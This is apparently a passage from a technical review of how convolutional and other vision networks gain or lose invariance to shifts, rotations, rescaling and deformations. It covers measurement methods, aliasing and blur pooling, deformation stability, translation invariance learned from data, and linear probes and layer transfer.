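| Conv 5 | 100 | 98 | 18 | 22 |

For mirror images and rescaling, the share of invariant features rises from the second layer and is close to 100 per cent by the fifth. It declines after the third layer only for the two transformations not expected in AlexNet's input, and even for those it is highest in the first layer. Invariance therefore does not generally peak in the middle layers.

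The values in all four columns fall from the first layer to the second, so approximate invariance shrinks with depth here, as the theory allows. Lenc and Vedaldi suggest that the pooling between the two layers causes this, because pooling over a grid of positions need not be invariant even when the feature maps are.

Because the map has already moved every response to its new position, a feature map can count as invariant in this table even if its response moves with the pattern. This helps explain why rescaling raised the uncorrected network's error to 61 per cent even though 98 per cent of the fifth layer's feature maps counted as invariant to it.

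### Separate scores for equivariance and invariance

Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, measured the two properties side by side without training any map. Their method has three steps:

1. For each position in a layer, list the responses of all the feature maps to all the test images. Do the same for the transformed images.
2. Keep the main patterns in each set, enough to explain 99 per cent of the variance.
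3. Find weighted combinations of positions in the two sets whose responses correlate as strongly as possible. This is canonical correlation analysis.

Let ρᵢ be the correlation of the i-th pair of combinations, wᵢ and vᵢ their weights, and r the number of pairs. The scores are

equivariance = (1/r) Σ ρᵢ and invariance = (1/r) Σ ρᵢ · |cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|.

If every pattern moves one place to the right, position 3 in the original responses matches position 4 in the new ones, so the correlation is 1 and equivariance is high. But the two combinations use different positions, so the cosine is 0 and invariance is low. If nothing moves, both scores are 1. In a test on artificially transformed responses, equivariance stayed above 0.85 under shifts, rotations and rescaling, while invariance dropped sharply. Both were near zero for random responses. The published formula compares weights on each set's own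 main patterns, not directly on positions, so the invariance score also depends on how well those patterns line up.

Lin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and tested it on images rotated by up to 15 degrees, shifted by up to 5 per cent and rescaled by up to 10 per cent. Equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth. Invariance rose from about 0.11 to about 0.34 in the deepest layer. Both patterns appeared within the first 10 of 200 passes through the training data and hardly changed afterwards.

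Invariance rises partly because the grid of positions shrinks with depth. The largest shift was 1.6 pixels, or 5% of the photographs' 32-pixel width. In a layer whose neighbouring units are 8 pixels apart, that shift is a fifth of the distance between units.

Augmenting the training images with similar transformations raised equivariance in the deepest layers from about 0.45 to 0.62, and invariance from 0.28 to 0.41. Dividing invariance by equivariance gives the average cosine, which measures how well the surviving information stays in place. It is about 0.12 in the early layers, 0.62 in the deepest layer without augmentation and 0.66 with it. Augmentation therefore hardly changed the alignment, and invariance rose mainly because more information survived the transformation in a linearly recoverable form.

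The task also matters. In a segmentation network, an encoder shrinks the feature maps and a decoder enlarges them again to label every pixel. Lin and colleagues found the usual pattern in the encoder. In the decoder, equivariance fell and then recovered when connections carried early, detailed feature maps directly from the encoder, as in a U-Net, but kept falling without these connections. An encoder trained on both classification and segmentation had higher equivariance (0.54) and invariance (0.22) at its narrowest point than one trained on either task alone.

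Larger networks trained on ImageNet gave a less tidy picture:

| Network | Equivariance through the layers | Invariance through the layers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Falls from 0.94 to 0.51 | Low in the middle, 0.14 at the end |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Stays relatively high | Rises late, to 0.28 |
| Vision transformer | 0.44, then 0.59, then 0.47 | Mostly 0.03 to 0.06 |
| MLP-Mixer | Rises from 0.36 to about 0.60 | Rises from 0.03 to 0.12, then about 0.09 |

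The last two networks divide the image into patches and have no stack of convolutional layers. Among the convolutional networks, invariance appears in the late layers, but it remains weak in ResNet-101. Removing or scrambling the vision transformer's information about patch positions lowered its average equivariance from 0.56 to between 0.45 and 0.47 but barely changed its invariance.

In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) identified a limitation of SEIS. It detects information that moves between positions within a feature map. When a rotation also moves information from one feature map to another, the correlation breaks down and SEIS registers a loss of equivariance. They confirmed this with a steerable network, which is designed so that rotations permute or mix its feature maps in a known way. The fall in equivariance that Lin and colleagues measured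 could therefore be partly due to reorganisation between feature maps.

Schlesinger and colleagues propose centred kernel alignment (CKA) as an alternative. It computes how similar each pair of images is according to a layer's responses, does the same for the transformed copies, and scores how well the two sets of similarities match. If the transformation only rotates or reflects the layer's space of responses, the similarities stay the same and the score is 1, so there is no need to know M_g.

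The advantage is easiest to see with a single filter for vertical edges. Turning an image by 180 degrees reverses the sign of the filter's responses, so comparing the new response map with the original map turned by 180 degrees gives a large error. Schlesinger and colleagues ran such a filter on all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4×4 pixels and measured how much information the original and rotated responses carried about each other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the result was 1 for half turns and 0.2 for quarter turns. The quarter-turn result is low because the filter misses the horizontal edges that a quarter turn makes vertical.

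They could measure information exactly only in such tiny examples, so they used CKA for real networks. Across six tasks and several architectures, augmentation usually made the last layer more equivariant. The exception was the task of adding colour to grey photographs, perhaps because it depends more on texture than on position.

CKA is a poor way to detect the aliasing that strides can cause. When Schlesinger and colleagues discarded alternate responses from a feature map without smoothing it first, the equivariance error rose by 62 per cent, from 0.134 to 0.217. CKA stayed at 0.999 because the aliasing changed every image's responses slightly but left the similarities between images almost unchanged.

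### Searching for unknown invariances

All these tests begin with a transformation that the researcher has chosen. A unit may tolerate changes that nobody thought to try. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, searched for such changes by extending activation maximization from one image to a set of images. For each unit, they looked for images x₁ to xₙ that maximize

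Σ u(xᵢ) + α · Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ · min d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The first term rewards strong responses, and the second rewards natural-looking images, using P from a separate model of photographs. The third rewards variety, measured as the smallest distance between any two images in the set. The researchers increased λ until the average response fell to 90 per cent of its maximum.

Maximizing the smallest distance between images, rather than the average, is important because it spreads them evenly. For a unit that responds to stripes at any position, maximizing the average would put half the images at one position and half at the opposite one. Ordinary activation maximization can miss the invariance altogether. For a model complex cell that responded well to stripes in every position but slightly better in one, four of six independent searches ended at the same image.

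In the fifth of VGG-19's sixteen convolutional layers, Cadena and colleagues could make the images at least twice as different from one another, and up to 100 times as different for some units, while reducing the response by no more than 10 per cent. The images could vary much less for units in a network with random weights, so training had produced most of this invariance.

The images revealed two kinds of unit, texture detectors and shape detectors. One texture detector responded to a dark grid regardless of the position and angle of its lines. One shape detector responded to a circular pattern only in the lower half of its receptive field, though the pattern's colour and size could vary. Units that were more tolerant of shifts tended to be less tolerant of local deformations.

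This complicates the third claim, because considerable invariance already exists in early layers and, among the layers that Cadena and colleagues studied, units in later layers tended to be less tolerant of shifts than units in earlier ones. The pattern also depends on the architecture. The early layers of a ResNet-50 had almost no units whose responses were unaffected by a texture's position, though the network was about as accurate as VGG-19.

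Cadena and colleagues measured the distance between images by the responses of the preceding layer. Their result therefore concerns what each unit ignores in its immediate input, and small amounts of new invariance at every layer could still add up to a large total. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) varied the layer at which they measured distance. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze (SnS), searches for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image at one layer (the stretch) but change a later unit's response as little as possible (the squeeze). It uses an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients, to vary the 4,096 numbers that control an image generator and keep the versions that best meet both goals.

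They applied SnS to 77 output units of a ResNet-50 trained adversarially, meaning on images altered to mislead it. Each reference was an image that strongly excited the unit. When they stretched the pixels themselves, the images ended up further from the reference than two ImageNet photographs typically are from each other, but the unit's response fell by only 34 per cent on average. Strong rotations, shifts and rescalings produced images closer to the reference but reduced the response more.

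What changed in the images depended on the stretched layer:

- Stretching the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast.
- Stretching a middle layer mainly changed texture and colour.
- Stretching a late layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects.

These descriptions are approximate, but a simple classifier could tell the three sets apart with more than 80 per cent accuracy. The last item suggests that viewpoint still strongly affects a late convolutional layer, and that the steps between that layer and the output remove much of the effect for the unit in question. This is a weaker result than invariance of the whole output, because the other 999 class scores can change while one stays roughly constant. Counting a 34 per cent loss as "invariant" is also generous, since Cadena and colleagues allowed only 10 per cent.

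People do not necessarily share the networks' invariances. Tausani and colleagues asked 25 volunteers to sort similar images into 12 categories. Images from the adversarially trained network were easier to recognise than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, but they became harder to recognise as the stretched layer got deeper. For the ordinary network, images from the late layer were the easiest to recognise.

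### Why the scores disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the scale of the responses. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* found that, in a small network trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs, responses varied much more in the fully connected layers than in the convolutional ones. A raw comparison would make the later layers look less stable just because their values are larger. The paper therefore divides by the variance across different images, much like the error ratio defined earlier.

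Even this ratio can be misleading for single units. At the edge of a digit image, where the background is always black, a unit may give the same response to every original. The variance across images is then close to zero, so a shift that brings part of a digit to the edge makes the ratio very large. The paper deals with this by averaging both variances over the whole feature map before dividing.

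The choice of threshold can also change the ranking of two units. Suppose each unit responds to four versions of its favourite image. For both units, 1 per cent of random inputs give a response above 7 and 2 per cent give one above 5.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 10, 6, 6, 6 | 10, 10, 10, 4 |
| S with G = 1% | 25 | 75 |
| S with G = 2% | 50 | 37.5 |
| Variance across versions | 4 | 9 |

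B looks three times as invariant as A under the stricter threshold, but A looks more invariant under the looser one and when measured by variance. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* objects that Goodfellow and colleagues gave no justification for choosing 1 per cent. In its experiments, their score often showed less invariance after augmentation, when it should have shown more, and also differed before and after the ELU activation function.

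The second result is unlikely to come from a flaw in the original score. ELU is a strictly increasing function, so it can't change which inputs are in a unit's top 1 per cent. But the paper estimated each threshold from a normal distribution to save memory, instead of finding the exact percentile, and ELU changes the shape of the distribution of activations. The same shortcut may have affected the result for augmentation.

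The choice of units to average affects a layer's score as much as the formula does. When comparing autoencoders, Goodfellow and colleagues averaged only the best-scoring 20 per cent of units, because a good layer might use some units for an object's identity and others for its position or angle. If 20 units in a layer of 100 score 60 and the rest score 5, this average is 60, while the average over all units is 16. Both averages are valid, but the average of the top units would rise with depth if a few units became very invariant, even if most became less so.

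Finally, researchers use transformations of very different sizes. Lin and colleagues rotated images by at most 15 degrees, and Lenc and Vedaldi by 90 degrees. Invariance to rotation can therefore rise with depth in the first study and stay low in the second without contradiction. Different types of transformation are even harder to compare, because it isn't obvious how many degrees of rotation equal a shift of ten pixels.

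*Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) measures the size of all transformations on one scale. It divides a transformation into small steps, adds up the pixel changes of all the steps, and takes the total along the path where it is smallest. The pixel distance between the first and last images is unsuitable because it stops growing once a shifted object no longer overlaps its old position. A classifier's score is the average size of the smallest transformation that changes the label it assigns.

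Fawzi and Frossard trained networks with one, two and three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, and invariance rose with each added layer. The third layer reduced the error rate only from 25.0 to 22.7 per cent but strongly increased invariance. They tested only the final label, so this is evidence that deeper networks are more invariant, not that later layers within a network are. Even in the three-layer network, a hardly visible transformation was enough to change the label for images with average or below-average scores.

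## Experiments on what causes invariance: pooling, training data and training

A network's tolerance of shifts could come from its architecture, its training images or the training process. Measurements on trained networks can't separate these causes, so researchers have varied them one at a time. Several experiments followed the discovery that networks designed to tolerate shifts, and trained on shifted images, can fail when an image moves by a single pixel.

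### A shift of one pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often a one-pixel shift changed a network's top prediction on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test, they cropped a square from each photograph and shifted the crop by one pixel. In another, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and shifted it by one pixel. They used pretrained networks from the PyTorch and Keras software libraries.

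| Network | Answers changed, moved square | Answers changed, shrunken photograph |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG-16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |

People can't see the difference between the two images in either test. Azulay and Weiss moved every image by the same amount rather than searching for a shift that would fool the network, as an attacker would. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, but one changed its prediction more than twice as often as the other in the first test, so the architecture can't be the only cause.

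### How stride creates false patterns

If every layer has stride 1, shifting the input doesn't change the sum over a feature map, apart from border effects. With a larger stride, the sum can change. Zhang (2019) illustrates this in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* with the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max pooling over non-overlapping pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves one place to the left and wraps around at the end, it gives 1, 1, 1, 1.

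It helps to split max pooling into two steps. The first takes the maximum of each pair of neighbours at every position, and the second keeps every other value:

| Step | Original row | Shifted row |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| Maximum at every position | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 |
| Keep every other value | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Blur first, then keep every other value | 0.5 1 0.5 1 | 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 |

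The first step is equivariant, because the second line of the table moves one place to the left. Its values average 0.75, but they include a rapid alternation that lowers every other position by 0.25 and raises the positions in between by 0.25. Keeping every other value selects only the lowered positions in the original row and only the raised ones in the shifted row, so the average becomes 0.5 for the original and 1 for the shifted row. The alternation now looks like a change in overall level. This is aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for the sampling grid appears as a coarser pattern that was not in the original values.

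Blurring removes the alternation before sampling. In the last line of the table, the blur has replaced each value with a weighted average of itself (weight ½) and its two neighbours (¼ each). The two results still differ, but both add up to 3, whereas without the blur they add up to 2 and 4. Azulay and Weiss proved more generally that if a feature map contains no pattern too fine for its sampling grid, the sum over the sampled map is the same after any shift.

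Zhang measured shift equivariance layer by layer in a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, using images that wrapped around at the edges. Every layer before the first subsampling step was perfectly equivariant. After that step, equivariance was exact only for shifts by an even number of pixels, and each further subsampling step doubled the required multiple. Azulay and Weiss put the total subsampling factor of InceptionResNetV2 at 60, so a shift must be a multiple of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is true of only one shift in 3,600.

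Azulay and Weiss also trained classifiers on layers at different depths of three networks. A one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5 per cent of answers based on early layers, and the share rose with depth, contrary to the usual account that invariance grows with depth. However, a classifier that has only early features may rely on coarse properties such as colour, which a shift hardly affects, so the comparison reflects the classifiers as well as the layers.

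### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang inserted a fixed blur before most subsampling steps in well-known networks and retrained them. To measure the effect, he shifted each image in two random ways and counted how often the network gave both copies the same label. For a VGG network on CIFAR-10, he also compared training with and without randomly shifted images, so the effects of architecture and data can be seen separately:

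| Same label for both copies | No blur | Blur seven cells wide |
|---|---|---|
| Training without shifted images | 88.1% | 98.1% |
| Training with shifted images | 96.6% | 98.8% |

The blur alone or shifted training images alone removed most of the inconsistency, and the blur removed slightly more. Without shifted training images, the blur also raised accuracy on shifted test images from 87.4 to 93.0 per cent, so the network did not become more consistent by giving the same output whatever the input.

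The gains on ImageNet were smaller. A blur five cells wide raised ResNet-50's consistency from 89.2 to 91.3 per cent and its accuracy from 76.2 to 77.0 per cent. Doubling the number of layers to make a ResNet-101 raised consistency only to 89.8 per cent.

Zhang also let training adjust the blur's weights in the CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy held steady, but consistency fell from 98.4 to 97.3 per cent with a five-cell blur. Training could have kept the original weights, but its objective does not directly reward consistency.

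When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's blurred ImageNet networks on shrunken photographs, a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15 per cent of the time. They explain that a ReLU can create new fine patterns after the blur has removed the old ones. For example, blurring a single response of 1 in a row of zeros with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every other value gives either 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0, depending on the position of the 1. Both rows add up to 8. But if the next unit subtracts 5 and applies a ReLU, the first row becomes all zeros and the second becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, so the sum now depends on the position.

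*Frequency Pooling* (2021) proposes a different subsampling method that is provably equivariant to shifts when a network uses it once, but may lose this property when a network uses it several times.

The most direct test is to remove subsampling. Azulay and Weiss trained two AlexNet-style networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both were about 80 per cent accurate, but only the one without subsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts, even for images shrunk to sizes it had never seen in training. Removing subsampling takes too much computation for large images, however. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that modern neural networks, like those of 2018, still struggle with small, realistic image transformations.

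### Networks with and without pooling

Pooling was supposed to absorb small deformations as well as shifts. Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*. For ImageNet, they laid a 5×5 grid of points over each photograph, moved each point by up to 10 pixels in each direction and smoothly stretched the image between the points. They then divided the change in each layer's responses by the typical difference between its responses to two unrelated images, much as in the error ratio defined earlier.

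They trained VGG-style networks that differed only in how they halved the height and width of their feature maps. On CIFAR-10 they compared five methods: max pooling, average pooling, keeping one value in four, a stride-2 convolution with a ReLU, and the same convolution without one. On ImageNet they compared max pooling with the strided convolution and ReLU. They trained each version from five random starting points.

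Before training, the networks with pooling were more stable, as the usual account predicts. After training, the difference had almost disappeared, and sensitivity changed across the layers in nearly the same way whichever method a network used. Networks without pooling had become stable, while those with max pooling had become significantly more sensitive, which suggests that pooling had initially made them too stable for the task.

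Ruderman and colleagues investigated whether the smoothness of the filters was the cause. A filter whose weights change little from cell to cell acts partly as an average, so it can have the same effect as a pooling layer. They measured roughness by dividing the sum of the differences between neighbouring weights by the sum of the weights' absolute values. A uniform 3×3 filter scores 0, the edge filter with −1, 0, +1 in every row scores 1, and untrained random filters score about 1.87 on average.

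Three experiments connect smooth filters with stability:

- Smoothing the random filters of an untrained network made its responses more stable, so smoothness is enough to produce some stability without any training.
- In an artificial task, each class consisted of deformed copies of a single handwritten digit. The stronger the deformations, the smoother the filters that training produced.
- Training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet made filters smoother in every architecture, including those with pooling.

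To find out whether the images alone could cause this, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels. The networks still had to tell the images apart, but the labels were unrelated to the images' content. This time, the different architectures ended with very different patterns of stability. The networks had become alike only when the labels were related to the content, so the cause is the relation between images and labels and not just the images.

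All these networks halved their feature maps at the same points and averaged each map at the end. The experiment therefore shows that pooling isn't needed to shrink the maps, but it doesn't test whether the shrinking itself is needed.

### Stability compared with noise

If tolerance of deformation matters for recognition, better networks should have more of it. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, found only a weak relation. (A diffeomorphism is a smooth deformation that can be undone, with no tearing or folding.) They found a much stronger one when they compared the effect of a deformation with that of random noise:

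R = ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖² / ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖².

Here f is the network's output or one layer's responses, τx is the deformed image, and η is noise that changes the pixels by as much as the deformation does on average. The numerator and denominator are both medians over many images. The main results use deformations that move pixels near the centre of the image by about one pixel.

In untrained networks, R was about 1 at every depth, so a smooth deformation had about as much effect as noise of the same size. After training, R fell steadily with depth. At the output of ResNets and EfficientNets trained on four image datasets, R was generally between 0.01 and 0.1. But in LeNet, a small early convolutional network, R stayed above 1 on most datasets, and in a fully connected network it rose during training.

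Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the test error was about 0.2 × √R, with a correlation of 0.97 on logarithmic scales. An R of 0.25 corresponds to an error of about 10 per cent, and an R of 0.01 to about 2 per cent. Neither depth nor shortcut connections predicted the error nearly as well. The study compared existing architectures and did not change R directly, so it can't establish that a lower R causes better accuracy.

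R can also be low when a network is not invariant to deformation. R is D/G, where D is the effect of the deformation and G the effect of the noise, each divided by the ordinary difference between two images. Suppose training raises D from 0.1 to 0.2 and G from 0.1 to 2. R then falls from 1 to 0.1, although the network has become less tolerant of deformation.

Petrini and colleagues found that this can happen. As they enlarged the training set, G always rose, while D rose or fell depending on the architecture and the data. They suggest that an accurate network has to change its output sharply near class boundaries, which makes it sensitive to small changes in general, and that a good network limits this sensitivity when the change is a smooth deformation.

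R began to fall only at about 1,000 training images and kept falling as more were added. Adding shifted, cropped and mirrored copies of the training images had only a mild effect on R. Shifted training images had a large effect in Zhang's experiment, but Zhang counted changed labels after shifts of any size, whereas R compares the effect of small deformations with that of noise.

Petrini and colleagues also dispute that one-pixel failures show instability to deformation. Some of those tests used images that looked very different from the training images, such as a shrunken photograph on a black background. In others, moving the crop added pixels at one edge and removed others at the opposite edge, which no smooth deformation would do. These features of the tests may partly explain why Azulay and Weiss found that answers changed more often with depth, while R improved with depth. The measures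 also differ, because a small change in a response can still change the answer if the response was close to a boundary between two classes.

### Pooling over positions and over channels

A network can become tolerant of deformation in two ways, which *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues, 2022) calls spatial pooling and channel pooling. Spatial pooling averages one feature map over neighbouring positions. Channel pooling combines maps whose filters are transformed versions of one another, as when Inception-V1 combines its detectors for left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads. Learned filters can do both, even without a pooling layer.

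To separate the effects of spatial and channel pooling, the researchers randomly shuffled the connections between the feature maps of successive layers in trained VGG networks. Each filter kept its weights but received a different map as its input. This preserves averaging over positions but destroys any useful combination of maps. R would fall with depth as before if the networks used only spatial pooling, and stay constant if they used only channel pooling. R fell, but by less than before, so the networks used both. However, shuffling also gives filters inputs that they never had in training, and some of the difference could come from this general disruption.

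As a second test, Tomasini and colleagues measured how much of each filter consisted of smooth patterns and how much of rapidly changing ones. In VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10, training made the filters smooth in layers 2 to 6 but not in layers 1, 7 and 8. Shuffling also did the most damage in those three layers, which supports the idea that they rely on channel pooling. After training on ImageNet, filters were smooth in every layer except the first. Ruderman and colleagues had similarly found that filters became smoother with depth in networks trained on ImageNet and rougher in those trained on CIFAR-10.

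To calculate the effect of spatial pooling exactly, Tomasini and colleagues designed two tasks with only two bright pixels on an empty background. In the first, the network had to decide whether the pixels were closer together than a set distance. In the second, it had to decide whether they lay in the same block of a fixed grid. A deformation moved each pixel by one place. Let A be the width of the effective receptive field. In trained networks, the effects changed with A as follows, until close to the last layers:

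| Task | Stride | Effect of deformation (D) | Effect of noise (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between pixels | 1 | Proportional to 1/A² | Proportional to A |
| Same block or not | Equal to filter width | Proportional to 1/A | Proportional to A |

With filters two cells wide and a stride of 2, each unit in layer k counts the bright pixels in its own block of 2^k pixels. Moving a pixel by one place changes the count only if the pixel crosses the edge of a block, and each layer halves the chance of that. With stride 1, a bright pixel spreads into the widening bell curve described earlier, and moving a wide curve by one place changes it very little. Doubling A cuts the effect of a deformation to a quarter with stride 1, but only to a half with stride 2.

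Sensitivity to noise grows because of the ReLU. Noise is positive in some pixels and negative in others, so averaging would normally cancel most of it. But the first ReLU removes the negative values in the empty background, and the remaining positive noise adds up from layer to layer.

In untrained networks, neither effect changed with depth. Training had turned the filters into near-uniform averages, although the architecture didn't require it. On these simple tasks, shuffling the feature maps made almost no difference, so the calculation describes only spatial pooling, not the channel pooling that networks also use on photographs.

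### Invariance learned from the training images

Training on shifted images may teach a network to ignore shifts only in images like those it has seen. Azulay and Weiss found that the positions and sizes of objects in ImageNet photographs are very unevenly distributed. Nearly all the pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups with the dog's face in the centre. A network can therefore classify every training image correctly without learning to recognise a small terrier in a corner.

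They scored how typical each test image was by comparing its features in a late layer of ResNet-50 with those of its ten closest training images. For the most typical images, a one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer. For the least typical, it did so nearly 30 per cent of the time, even though the images were shifted as they had been in training. Networks are also less confident about unusual images, so a smaller disturbance can change their answers. But confidence seemed to predict the failures less well than typicality did.

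Larger shifts test invariance more strictly because they can move an object to a place where the network has never seen it. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, placed objects 50 pixels wide at the left edge of a black canvas 224 pixels wide. They trained seven networks until each recognised at least 95 per cent of the objects there, then tested them on the same objects all over the canvas. The training and test images differed only in position, so any loss of accuracy must have come from the shift.

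Starting from random weights, AlexNet and VGG-16 were at chance level on all five sets of objects. The only network that did well on most sets was DenseNet-121. Starting from weights already trained on ImageNet, every network did better. Biscione and Bowers then tested VGG-16 with handwritten characters:

| Earlier training of VGG-16 | Training at one location | Accuracy over the whole canvas |
|---|---|---|
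| None | 26 letters | 5% (chance is 3.8%) |
| ImageNet | 26 letters | 84% |
| Letters all over the canvas | 10 digits | 96.8% |

In the last row, all the digits in the training data were at the left edge. The network learned position invariance from the letters, and this invariance extended to the digits.

VGG-16 fails without such training because its fully connected layers have separate weights for each position in the last feature map, so training at one location does little to train the weights for the others. Averaging each map before these layers raised accuracy to 98 per cent, even when training started from random weights. The same averaging, which is standard in ResNet-50, did not help that network. Its accuracy varied across the canvas in a checkerboard pattern, which researchers usually attribute to stride. Zhang's blur, which works well for small shifts, helped only slightly with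 these large ones.

The training images also have to vary in the right way. In one experiment, Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine areas and showed a different two of 18 letters in each. The network saw letters everywhere, but it recognised each letter only in its own area and didn't generalise to digits in new places. In another experiment, 25 letters appeared everywhere and one only in the upper right quarter, and the network never recognised that letter elsewhere. In both cases, position helped to predict the label, so training did not teach the network to ignore it.

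*Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2021) also traces invariance to variation in the data. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* reports a related check on whether invariance depends on the random starting weights. Networks that started from different weights developed remarkably similar invariance in their internal responses, but changing the image collection or the type of transformation altered that invariance.

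Networks can also lose invariance learned in this way. Biscione and Bowers compared the next-to-last layer's responses to the same object in different places, on a scale where 1 means identical responses and 0 means they differ as much as responses to two different objects. Untrained networks almost always scored below 0.2. After training on objects all over the canvas, networks averaged 0.83 for kinds of object they had never seen. Further training at one location lowered the scores. Networks that had recognised at least 95 per cent of a set of computer-generated objects anywhere on the canvas recognised only 79.6 per cent after more training with the same objects at the left edge.

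## What information each layer still holds

A unit can be invariant to a property of an image that its layer as a whole still encodes. Suppose one unit responds to a dog anywhere in the picture, and another responds only to a dog on the left. The first unit is invariant to the dog's position, but the two responses together show whether the dog is on the left. Similar cases occur in trained networks. For example, Tausani and colleagues found output units that tolerated viewpoint changes that strongly affected a late layer.

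A layer can encode an object's position exactly even if each of its units looks almost invariant to position. Let p be the position, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and suppose two units respond with 10 + 0.1p and 10 − 0.1p. Neither response differs from 10 by more than 1 per cent, but subtracting the second from the first and multiplying by 5 gives exactly p. Researchers therefore train a decoder on many of a layer's responses at once to find out what information it holds.

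### Reading the class from each layer

The simplest decoder is a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed as a general tool for studying networks. They keep the network's weights fixed, record the responses h at one layer, and train a linear classifier on them:

class probabilities = softmax(W·h + b).

Training adjusts only W and b, so the probe doesn't affect the network it measures.

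A probe measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information in a layer, not how much information there is. Information about the class, like information about a nuisance, can't increase from layer to layer, but it can become easier to use. Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, each either dark (0) or bright (1), and its class is "edge" if they differ and "uniform" if they match. No threshold on a weighted sum of a and b can separate the two edges from the two uniform images. If the next layer computes ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), its responses add up to 1 for both edges and 0 for both uniform images, so a linear probe makes no mistakes, even though the layer has lost the information that distinguishes the bright uniform image from the dark one.

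Alain and Bengio trained probes on a ResNet-50 that was already trained to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. These are some of the error rates:

| Layer | Feature maps | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 99% |
| Block 3 | 256 | 88% |
| Block 7 | 512 | 76% |
| Block 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
| Block 16 (last) | 2,048 | 31% |

The error rose only once between consecutive blocks, by one percentage point. Alain and Bengio found this regularity surprising because training requires only the last layer's features to be linearly separable.

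Their method exaggerates the contrast somewhat. To keep the probes small, they averaged each feature map over all positions. At the input, this leaves only three numbers, the average amounts of red, green and blue, while the last block supplies 2,048. Some of the improvement with depth occurs without training. In a small network for handwritten digits, the probe error fell from 8 to 2 per cent across the layers while the weights were still random, and the first ReLU made the biggest difference.

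### Moving layers to a new task

Probes for the training classes can't show whether a layer also holds information that those classes don't need. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested this in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* by reusing layers for other classes. They randomly divided ImageNet's classes into two halves, A and B, and trained a separate eight-layer network, similar to AlexNet, on each half. Then they copied the first n layers of the network trained on A, froze them, and trained new upper layers on B.

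Copying can lower accuracy even if the features suit the new task perfectly. Neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training, and newly trained upper layers may not find an equally good match. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues also froze the first n layers of network B and retrained the upper layers on B again. The comparison separates two losses:

- loss from splitting the network = accuracy of network B − accuracy with B's own frozen layers
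- loss from task-specific features = accuracy with B's own frozen layers − accuracy with A's frozen layers

Network B was 62.5 per cent accurate on its 500 classes. With A's layers, the result depended on how many they copied:

| Layers copied from A | Total loss | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Almost none | |
| 3 | Slight | Splitting |
| 4 or 5 | Larger | Splitting |
| 6 or 7 | Larger, about 8 percentage points at layer 7 | Task-specific features |

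Features specific to A became the main problem only at layers 6 and 7, which are fully connected. Without the control, the losses at layers 4 and 5 would have looked like evidence of the same problem. Even with seven layers from A, the network recognised B's classes about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for guessing. Those layers evidently held a lot of information about distinctions that training on A had not required.

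How much of a layer's information is useful depends on the new task. A random split of ImageNet's classes puts about half of its 13 kinds of cat in each half, so features learned for some cats can help with others. When Yosinski and colleagues instead put man-made objects in one half and natural ones in the other, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points at the last copied layer. The copied features still worked better than random filters, which brought accuracy close to chance when they filled the first three or more layers.

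Letting the copied layers continue to learn removed the loss in accuracy. These networks were on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than networks trained only on B, and 2.1 points more accurate when at least five layers came from A. Control networks that started from B's own layers and trained equally long did not improve in this way, so extra training time does not explain the gain.

### Position, size and pose

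Neuroscientists who study object recognition in monkeys found that every object property they tested, including position, size and pose, was easiest to read from the top hidden layer of a convolutional network, although the network had been trained only to categorise ImageNet photographs. They rendered 64 three-dimensional objects, including boats, chairs and faces, at random positions, sizes and angles over unrelated photographs. They then trained linear classifiers and regressions on the network's responses to these 5,760 images. The result for position is the opposite of what the disputed information bottleneck account predicts, which is that position should be harder to read from later layers.

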